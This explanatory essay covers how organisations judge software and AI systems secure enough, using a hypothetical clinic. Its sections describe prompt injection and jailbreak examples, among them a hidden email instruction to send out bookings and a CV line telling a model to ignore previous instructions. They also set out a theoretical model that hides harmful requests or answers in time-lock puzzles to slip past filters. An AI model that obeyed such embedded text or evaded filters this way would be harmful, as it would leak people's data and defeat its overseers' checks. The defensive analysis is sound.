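# Choosing an acceptable level of security for complex software and AI systems

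## What it means for a system to be secure enough

An acceptable level of security is the amount of protection at which the people responsible for a system judge it fit for a given use. Most security engineers believe that nobody can make a complex system fully secure. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which help attackers, and finding each one takes time and money. A hospital, a bank or a company that sells an AI model therefore has to decide when the system is secure enough to stop looking for mistakes and put it to use.

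Official definitions give a general standard for this decision but no numerical threshold. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the preparedness agency of the US health department, defines adequate security as security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm" that loss or misuse of information would cause. Systems engineers use a similar standard. Winstead, Chan and Willett write in *System Security*, an article in an online reference work for the profession, that a system should be "as secure as reasonably practical" and still meet the minimum that its stakeholders expect. A manager who adopts either definition still has to work out which harms to consider, who might cause them and how likely they are.

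### One website, several intruders

A hypothetical clinic has a thousand patients and a website where they book, move and cancel appointments. Each patient logs in with a username and a four-digit PIN sent by post. Receptionists log in with a password and can see everyone's bookings.

A security policy states what a system must prevent or allow, and the clinic needs one before anyone can say whether its booking site is secure. Schneider (2007), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a draft textbook, builds such policies from three kinds of property. Confidentiality concerns who may learn what. Only the patient and the staff may see a booking, and for some patients even the existence of a record has to stay private (Schneider's example is people who once attended an alcohol rehabilitation centre). Integrity concerns which changes are allowed, such as letting only the patient or a receptionist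 move an appointment. Availability concerns when the system must respond, for instance on a Monday morning when the clinic's telephone lines are full. These properties can conflict. For example, switching the site off would keep its data perfectly confidential but make it unavailable.

The clinic also needs a threat model, which states its assumptions about who may attack and with what access, skill and resources. Schneider advises settling this before designing any defence, because a designer who starts with the defence may guard against the wrong attacker. He gives a ranking of attackers, based on work by a US Defense Science Board task force, that runs from people who cause trouble by accident, through hobbyist hackers, vengeful employees and criminals, to nation-states.

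Whether the PIN is secure enough depends heavily on the attacker. System Overlord, a security engineer's blog, works through the arithmetic for a PIN of this kind. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so an attacker with unlimited guesses needs about 5,000 tries on average, which a simple script can make in tens of minutes. If the site locks an account after ten wrong guesses, the chance of getting in falls to 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. A former partner who wants to see one patient's bookings will almost certainly fail. But an attacker who has the usernames of all thousand patients gets ten guesses at each account under the same lock, and the chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent (System Overlord gives 64).

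Suppose the clinic replaces the PINs with long passwords. Guessing them becomes hopeless, but a state agency can get in without guessing. *Who Is the Opponent?*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the British agency GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in 2010–11. The attackers identified three key technical staff, took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn, and then used their administrator rights to install malware on dozens of servers. A clinic this size might have one part-time administrator, and no rule about patients' passwords would stop any of those steps.

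So the website is adequate against a casual intruder but inadequate against a state agency. Mickens (2014) makes this point with a joke table of threat models in *This World of Ours*. He suggests strong passwords against a prying former partner, strong passwords and common sense against organised criminals, and "Magical amulets?" against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The table leaves out how methods spread from one kind of attacker to another. Spies' tools quite often reach criminals sooner or later, as Anderson warns in *Who Is the Opponent?*, so a clinic that no agency cares about may still face an agency's methods some years later.

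### Flaws, remaining risk and what to do about it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break the security policy. It may be in the design (the original site set no limit on guesses), the code, or the configuration (an installer keeps the default settings and leaves the receptionists' page open to the whole internet). An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as the script that tries one PIN after another. Writing an exploit can take rare expertise, but Schneider observes that once somebody has packaged an attack and put it on the web, virtually anyone can launch it.

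Schneider expects any non-trivial system to have vulnerabilities, but he holds that a system can count as secure even if its owners haven't found them all. He advises owners to concentrate on the flaws that attackers in their threat model could exploit, and either remove those flaws or limit the damage an attack could do. He also warns that a flaw nobody can exploit today may become exploitable later. A judgment that a system is secure enough therefore goes out of date even if the system itself doesn't change.

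Residual risk is the risk that remains after the clinic has applied its protective measures. The *residual risk* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary has nearly the same wording. For the site with the ten-guess lock, the residual risk included the 63 percent chance that somebody with a full list of usernames would get into an account. With long passwords, it comes from other sources, such as an undiscovered flaw in the booking software or a receptionist who reads her password to a caller posing as the new technical manager.

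Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk. The risk owner is the person who answers for the risk and may accept it. At the clinic, that might be the senior partner, but it would not be the technician who installed the site. To decide, the partner needs a security threshold, meaning the level of protection or residual risk at which the site is fit for its use. *Risk and risk management*, part of a handbook from the US certification body HITRUST, sets the threshold at the upper limit of an organisation's risk tolerance, so residual risk is tolerable only below that limit. The partner still has to decide where the limit should be.

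The partner also has to know the residual risk, and cannot learn it by reading the code. Assurance is the grounds for believing that a system meets its security policy. Schneider prefers evidence about the system itself, such as tests or program analysis, to evidence about the people who wrote it or the process they followed. Evidence about people and process is cheaper, but a certificate that the vendor's programmers passed an examination is weak evidence about this particular website. Even good tests show only that the site withstands certain attacks. They cannot establish that it is safe from a given adversary, because nobody has a method for listing every attack that adversary might try.

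Once the clinic knows of a risk, it has four ways to treat it. NIST's *800-39, Managing Information Security Risk*, speaks of mitigating, avoiding, sharing or transferring, and accepting risk. In the clinic's case:

- It can reduce the risk, by making an attack harder or its consequences smaller. Longer passwords do the one, and deleting old bookings does the other. If the clinic cannot yet repair a flaw, it can fall back on a compensating control, a measure that reduces exposure to the flaw without removing it, such as closing the login page to foreign addresses until the vendor supplies a fix.
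- It can avoid the risk by not doing the risky thing. The clinic might take bookings for its addiction service by telephone only, so that the website holds no record of them.
- It can transfer the risk, through insurance or a contract that makes the hosting company liable. This moves the financial loss, though the patients' records stay exactly as exposed as before.
- It can accept the risk, in which case the senior partner signs a note that says what could happen and why the clinic will carry on regardless.

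### How attackers differ from accidents

Other engineers also accept residual risk, and people cross bridges even though the designers cannot rule out collapse. Security differs because attackers respond to improvements in the design. As System Overlord puts it, making a building's doors stronger does not increase the force of the wind on its windows. Burglars who meet a stronger door, however, will try the windows instead. Similarly, an attacker who cannot guess the clinic's long passwords will telephone the receptionist.

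Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to work on Murphy's computer, where errors occur at random, while a secure program has to work on Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time. He took the phrase "Satan's computer" from a paper on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identities and agree on secret keys.

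*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes a bank fraud that shows how attackers pick the weakest point. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other customer's money. He had no need to break the encryption, because nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account. Random damage to a magnetic strip would hardly ever turn one customer's account number into another valid one, but the thief could make that change whenever he liked, and he later taught others to do it.

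Years of trouble-free running are also weaker evidence of security against attack than of safety from accidents. Anderson and Needham describe a protocol of 1982 in which one user, Alice, sends another, Bob, a secret key and a time stamp under her digital signature. The signed part does not name Bob, so he can pass it on to a third user, Charlie, and pose as Alice until the time stamp expires. The protocol has only three messages, yet nobody noticed the flaw for twelve years. Honest users would never have run into it, because the protocol always works between them.

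Some standard protections against accidents work less well against attacks. A second server protects a clinic against a failed disk because two disks seldom fail on the same night. But Schneider points out that an attack that succeeds against one copy of a system would likely succeed against the others if repeated. Each extra copy of the patients' records also gives a thief another place to steal them from. The clinic can reasonably estimate the chance of two disks failing together by multiplying their separate probabilities, but the same calculation can be badly wrong for attacks, since one person may cause both failures.

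### An assistant that reads the email

The clinic now adds an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads incoming email, drafts answers and moves appointments in the booking system.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI model reads and that the model follows as an instruction. A stranger could email the clinic to ask about opening hours and add a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to send the week's bookings to an outside address.

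A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For example, if the developer has barred the model from giving drug doses, a patient might still get one by asking for a scene from a novel in which a doctor reads the dose aloud.

In the jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's limits, whereas in the email case an outsider attacks the clinic, which only let its assistant read incoming email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* calls the email attack indirect because the instruction is hidden in content that the model has to read. It uses "direct" only for an attacker who types the instruction into the chat field.

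Despite its modest duties, the assistant changes the clinic's threat model, because emails from strangers used to go to a receptionist and now go to software that can alter bookings. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, prompt injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The NCSC classes it as a residual risk that no product can fully remove, because a language model is "inherently confusable" about what counts as an instruction. The clinic can still choose any of the four treatments. For example, it could reduce the risk by having a receptionist approve each reply before it goes out, or avoid much of it by denying the assistant access to the booking system.

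### Two separate questions

People who argue about whether the clinic is safe enough often disagree about two things. One is whether security can ever be complete. Some people think no complex system can be fully secure, because some flaw will always remain. Others think engineers can eliminate whole classes of flaw. The standard example is SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the visitor's input as an instruction, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains.

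The other question is how much security is enough if complete security is out of reach. There are four main views, and an organisation can hold more than one of them:

- Protection should stop where it costs more than it saves; in *Management Issues* (2001), Anderson warns against assuming that the only possible response to a vulnerability is to fix it.
- A system must meet a fixed standard for its use, whatever its owner's own calculation of costs and losses.
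- Owners keep a system secure in operation, by finding and repairing flaws for as long as it runs.
- Owners should refuse or restrict some uses; an NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place for a language model.

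## The case that no complex system can be fully secure

The best-known statement of this belief is probably from the cryptographer Adi Shamir: "Absolutely secure systems do not exist." Writers usually trace it to *Cryptography: State of the Science*, the lecture he gave after sharing the 2002 Turing Award for RSA encryption. It was the first of his three laws of security. The others are that halving your vulnerability means doubling your expenditure, and that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. Shamir presented the laws as lessons from experience and didn't offer a proof.

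The first law is about whole systems, but some components of a system can be perfect in a precise sense. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this hides the message's content even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Soviet agencies used one-time pads in the same decade, but the manufacturers duplicated some pages, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. Shannon's proof was still correct, but it assumed that nobody would reuse a key.

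### Questions that no program can answer about every program

People who want to support Shamir's law with more than experience often turn to the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes with the right answer. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every question about what programs compute is undecidable, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

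*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, adapts Rice's theorem to harmful actions. Suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it would ever delete the clinic's patient records. Take any program P and build a new program that simulates P, without letting it touch anything, and deletes the records if and only if P stops. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

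Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses in the 1980s, gave a more direct argument about viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a vendor sells a detector D that examines any program and always says correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program C that contains a copy of D, runs it on C itself, and does the opposite of what D predicts:

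- If D answers "virus", C stops without infecting anything. C is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs, and D was wrong again.

The vendor can update the detector D to recognise the attacker's program C, but the updated detector is a new program, and the attacker can build a new C around it.

Cohen's contradiction rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. A detector that flags every program will never miss a virus. The clinic could do something similar by letting its computers run only a short list of approved programs. This would block many harmless programs, but it would also block C.

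Access rights raise a similar problem. *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table under stated conditions. For example, the owner of a file may give somebody else the right to read it. An administrator wants to know whether any sequence of commands could put a right into a cell where it does not belong.

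Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of commands, whether a right can leak. They showed that the commands can imitate any computation, with the rights in certain cells of the table representing the symbols in the computer's memory. A right then leaks exactly when the computation reaches its final state. They also showed that a procedure does exist for systems in which each command makes only one elementary change to the table, although it may take a very long time.

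All these theorems concern a single procedure that must work for infinitely many cases, so they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. Anyone who reads a program that only prints the clinic's opening hours and stops can confirm that it will delete nothing. Researchers have proved far more about much larger programs, including the kernel of an operating system. Engineers can also restrict how they write programs so that the programs can be checked. Amer and colleagues give the example of programs that must finish within a number of steps calculable from their text. A checker can run these programs to see what they do.

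Watching a program run can also avoid the need to predict its behaviour. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can stop a program just before it takes a forbidden action, without interfering with anything else. To do this, the monitor must see every action in time and know which ones are forbidden. It can recognise a command to delete the records, but if the harm lies in what a new file would do when someone later runs it, the monitor would again have to predict a program's behaviour, which is undecidable in general.

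Undecidability therefore gives Shamir's law only partial support. It rules out a universal scanner that could determine whether any given program the clinic buys is safe. A vendor may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, especially if its programmers wrote it with a proof in mind.

### Trust in the tools underneath

Suppose the vendor's programmers have checked every line of the booking software. The computer does not run those lines directly. Another program, the compiler, translates them into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a corrupt compiler could defeat the check:

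1. He changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. The text of the login program stays clean, but anyone who reads the text of the compiler can see the change.
2. He adds a second change, which recognises when the compiler is translating a copy of itself and inserts both changes into the result. This is possible because programmers often write a compiler in the language that it translates.
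3. He translates the altered text once, installs the resulting compiler, and puts the original clean text back.

From then on, anyone who rebuilds the compiler from its clean source code must use the corrupt compiler, which produces another corrupt one. Nobody can find the secret password by reading either program's source code. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves, and warned that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in the code built into the processor.

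His argument shows that reading a program's text is not enough, but not that any particular compiler is corrupt. In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a test for the attack, called diverse double-compiling. The tester translates the clean text of the suspect compiler with a second compiler from an independent source, then uses the result to translate the same text again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and gives the same output every time, the final product should match it bit for bit. A match is good evidence that the suspect compiler is clean, unless both compilers carry the same trick. The clinic's vendor still has to trust something, but an attacker now has to corrupt two unrelated tools to avoid detection.

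### What the policy and the model of the machine leave out

Even with trustworthy tools, a proof of security shows only that a description of a machine satisfies a written policy. If the policy or the description leaves something out, people can still be harmed even though the proof is correct.

Under the clinic's policy, only the patient and the staff may see a booking. Even if the website enforced this perfectly, a violent husband could force his wife to log in and show him her appointments. To protect her, the clinic might need a way to hide some bookings even from the patient's own account, which nobody considered when writing the policy. Stricter rules can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy someone needs. For instance, if the clinic barred its AI assistant from mentioning drug doses, the assistant could not warn a patient who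 had taken too much.

Attackers can also do harm without breaking the literal terms of a security policy. Many systems try to ensure that a computer runs only approved code. Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that an attacker can get around this without adding any code of his own. If a flaw lets the attacker overwrite the list of places a program returns to after each subtask, he can run short fragments of the approved code already in memory in an order he chooses.

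The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploited side effects that standard descriptions of processor instructions left out. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched can stay in a small, fast memory called a cache. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret, then work out the secret by timing later reads, because cached data loads faster. A program could pass a proof based on the standard descriptions and still leak secrets this way.

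Engineers can add timing to the description once they know it matters. But no proof within a description can show that the description is complete. This is a stronger argument for Shamir's law than undecidability, because it applies even to a small program with a flawless proof. It shows only that confidence in such a program depends partly on observing real machines and users, not that every such program has an exploitable flaw.

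### No boundary between data and instructions

The clinic's AI assistant has a weakness that the database behind its website can avoid. David C, the technical director who wrote the NCSC's December 2025 guidance on prompt injection, explains the difference by comparing the attack with SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. In such a query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the visitor's text, which the database engine treats as a value. If a visitor types a command into the surname field, the engine only searches for a patient whose surname matches that text.

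A language model has no such gap. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and repeatedly predicts the next token from everything so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same calculation, and nothing in that calculation ensures that only the recruiter can give instructions.

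Developers can tag the CV as data, train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but he sees them as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

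He also compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model cannot reliably make that check because it may mistake the attacker's text for the user's request.

David C bases this argument on how current models work, and he claims only "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. A future kind of model might have the missing boundary. Ordinary code around today's models can also limit what a successful injection achieves. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav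 Bista. The clinic's assistant might still follow a hidden instruction in a stranger's email to send out the week's bookings, but it would have no access to them because the stranger has none.

### A disputed proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that developers put around an AI model to stop it from complying with forbidden requests. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a machine can apply leaves some true statements unprovable.

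Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of computer programs, and the argument has five steps:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless remark about the weather in front of it.
2. Choose a large number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
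3. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of every such truth. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program has to contain the number n, but even a million takes only 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the program stays the same length whatever n is. For a large enough n, the search program is shorter than n bits.
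5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced it, and the proof that the checker had just accepted would be wrong. So the search never succeeds. The checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow, even if every step before it is sound. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that output x, and a filter can block x without knowing that length. Vassilev also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

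A filter that refuses everything is a counterexample. It lets no prompt through, even though it blocks infinitely many prompts and the checker cannot confirm the statement about program length for any of them. A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" is another, since a simple text search can enforce that rule without error. Users could still ask about explosives in other words, but that is because the rule doesn't cover everything its author wanted to block, which is a problem the proof doesn't address.

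Vassilev mentions a more relevant kind of statement, namely that x is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. If no checker could confirm certain true statements of this kind, a filter that relied on a checker could miss attacks. But the proof uses the statement about program length. The search in step 3 must also go through the blocked prompts up to a given length, so it needs a way to identify which prompts are in the set. Any program that can do this could itself serve as an exact filter for the set.

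Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, and Vassilev gives a second theorem for them. The set of blocked prompts is then finite, and programs of n bits or fewer may be able to output every prompt in it. If they can, the statement that a prompt requires a program longer than n bits is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker will not confirm a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm. The proof makes n larger, which makes this problem worse. A program can output any prompt by containing it, so once n is well above the maximum prompt length, the statement is false for every prompt.

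*IEEE Security & Privacy* published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). In the published abstract, Vassilev leaves out the preprint's phrase about extending Gödel's theorem to AI but still claims to establish limits on how robust AI security can be. NIST continues to invoke Gödel in its announcement.

Vassilev has better support for his practical advice, which is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He cites attackers who got past filters on bomb-making by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters, and others who led a model towards a forbidden answer by escalating gradually. These failures of particular guardrails are a good reason to follow the advice whether or not the theorem holds.

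Amer and colleagues prove a narrower result about guards that inspect a model's output. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, because any procedure that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard, and any exact guard decides the policy. A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made finitely many, an engineer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible.

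A guard that refuses everything is consistent with this theorem, since it blocks every permitted output along with the forbidden ones. An exact guard is also possible for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever delete a file, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so an exact guard exists in principle, though the theorem doesn't show that building one is practical.

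A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one, but they have no general method for finding it. They also warn that a low average error offers little reassurance if some users are attackers. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attacks get a forbidden output past the guard, and each success costs at least £1 million. The expected loss is then at least £50 per use, however well the guard works for everyone else.

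### Filters with less time than the model

A developer also needs a filter that answers quickly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a fast filter can always protect a slower, more powerful model by rejecting harmful prompts. The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, so rejecting everything does not count as a solution.

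Their answer is no, and their argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which a computer can solve only after a set amount of work. They use a version that Shamir devised with Ronald Rivest and David Wagner in 1996. The puzzle-maker multiplies two secret primes to get N, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it many times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. With the toy primes 7 and 11, N is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

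Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can divide that exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, instead. The answer is then 2^4, or 16. With very large primes and an enormous number of squarings, the puzzle-maker still finishes quickly. Cryptographers assume that everybody else must do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

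An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request. He encrypts the request with the puzzle's answer as the key, which makes it look like random bits. He then takes a program that writes innocent prompts, such as questions about gardening, by choosing randomly between words, and replaces the random choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The model, which has more time, recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

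Ball and colleagues had to design a model that behaves this way, and they admit that it may be contrived. Their theorem therefore shows that some possible models have no adequate fast filter, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes the stronger claim that systems with such filters can never be completely safe. Ball and colleagues also conclude broadly that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model. They defend this conclusion by noting that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that current models decode hidden requests in gardening questions. The nearest realistic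 case may be a supplier who deliberately trains this behaviour into a model, much as Thompson altered his compiler.

A stronger result holds if the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret key or a published one. No filter that runs in a practical amount of time can then pick out the harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's answers, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. Here the model makes the puzzle itself and uses it to hide a harmful message in an ordinary-looking answer. The model has the secret primes and can take the shortcut, but the filter cannot solve the puzzle in a practical amount of time. An imaginary judge, representing the outside world, solves the puzzle and declares the answer harmful.

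The theorem about fast prompt filters would not apply if a developer gave the filter as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to make sure such a powerful filter was itself safe, and that a developer who had a trustworthy one could use it in place of the untrusted model.

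## The case that whole classes of flaw can be eliminated

Some engineers accept that no complex system is perfectly secure but object that vendors can use this to excuse flaws that a well-known technique would have prevented. In March 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, complained in a joint alert that vendors were still shipping products open to SQL injection, two decades after the flaw and its remedies became widely known. They noted that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007 and asked vendors to eliminate the whole class.

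A class of flaw is a set of mistakes with a common cause. Engineers eliminate a class by changing their tools to prevent those mistakes or catch them before the program runs. This approach doesn't depend on anyone finding the flaws one by one, whereas Mozilla's claim that a program's defects are finite helps only if someone does.

### Keeping commands and values apart

Suppose the clinic's programmer builds a database search by joining pieces of text. The program writes `surname = '`, adds whatever the visitor typed, and closes the quotation mark. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this condition:

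`surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ended the surname early, so the rest of his text became part of the command. The database now looks for patients whose surname is x or for whom 1 equals 1, which is true of every patient.

With a parameterised query, the database engine would look for a patient with the surname `x' OR '1'='1` and find nobody. The programmer doesn't need to list dangerous inputs, and an attacker gains nothing by inventing new ones.

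This protects one query, but a large company has many thousands, and a programmer in a hurry may still paste a visitor's input into one of them. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes a remedy. Google's database library accepts only queries of a special type, which programmers can build only from text fixed in the source code. If a programmer tries to add a visitor's input to the command, the program doesn't compile. Reviewers can then concentrate on the library and a few approved exceptions.

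### Languages that prevent memory errors

In the languages C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. If a program reserves space for a surname of 20 characters and copies in 200 without checking, the other 180 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This error, called a buffer overflow, may let an attacker who chooses those characters carefully take control of the program. Another common error is using memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have filled it with something else.

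The language Rust prevents both errors in ordinary code. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and rejects any program that might use memory after its release. The compiler often can't determine a surname's length in advance, so it adds a check that stops the program if the text would overflow. An attacker might still crash the booking site this way, but couldn't take it over.

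Google has published the most detailed figures on what this achieves. It began writing new parts of Android, its operating system for phones, in Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). ThreatDown reports that their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts it below 20 percent in 2025. Because the number of memory errors also fell, their shrinking share can't be explained only by other flaws becoming more common.

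Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares the density of memory flaws in Rust with that in C and C++. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust figure depends on a single flaw, and researchers have had much longer to search the older code. But even if Android's Rust contained a hundred times as many memory flaws as Google has found, their density would still be only a fiftieth of that in C and C++.

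The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Rust allows programmers to mark blocks of code as "unsafe" so that they can do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling code written in C. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in such blocks, and the overflow came from one of them. Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden areas, and a program crashes if it writes into one. Vander Stoep uses the case to answer people who ask why they should bother with Rust if it can still have memory flaws. He replies that a drastic drop in the density of these flaws also strengthens the other defences, since attackers often chain several memory flaws together to get past them.

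He also disputes that security has to slow developers down. Google's engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust. The changes compared were similar in size and came from overlapping groups of developers. Google didn't assign the languages at random, though, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work teams chose to do in Rust.

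Writing new code in Rust does not fix flaws in existing C++ code. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical buffer overflow in the Android code that makes preview images. Attackers could exploit the flaw without any action by the user. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) notes that the affected C++ file carries a copyright date of 2017.

### What curl's count can show

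Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs inside many other products. It is nearly thirty years old and written in C. In November 2026, Stenberg reported in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. He judged that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3 percent. He concluded that a Rust version of curl would still have had the other 67.

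A flaw that the curl project announced in December 2024 illustrates the rest. Under certain conditions, when one website redirected curl to another, curl sent the second site the user's password for the first. The mistake was in the program's logic and involved no invalid memory access. OSnews' *A twenty five year old curl bug* quotes Stenberg's calculation that the flaw had been in curl for 9,039 days.

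The 17 percent can't be compared directly with Android's 76 percent in 2019. Google's percentage came from security bulletins covering critical and high-severity flaws, whereas curl's includes minor ones. According to an earlier figure from OSnews, C accounted for about 40 percent of all vulnerabilities over curl's whole history, but about half of the high and critical ones. The project has also tested curl since 2017 by fuzzing, which means feeding it large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors because they often cause crashes, but it can miss flaws that don't, such as sending a password to the wrong site.

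So curl's count is good evidence that a mature, heavily tested C program can have many flaws that a safer language wouldn't prevent, but it is poor evidence about a new C program, where nobody has yet found and fixed the memory errors. The count also depends on Stenberg's judgment, since he reviews each flaw by hand and asks whether the project would likely have avoided it without C, as he explained in *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025). He has firmly ruled out a rewrite, and nobody can check what flaws a Rust version would have had over the same thirty years.

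One group says it spent $8,600 on AI agents that rewrote curl in Rust, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. In the same weeks, by the count of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the real project fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still had. He thinks the agents succeeded because curl's documentation and thousands of tests specified exactly what to build. If he is right, a company with poorly documented software would find a rewrite much harder, even if the agents cost very little.

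### A kernel with a proof

Rust cannot prevent a program from sending a password to the wrong site, because the compiler has no information about which site is the right one. Formal verification can prevent this kind of mistake. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, which can include rules about where passwords may be sent.

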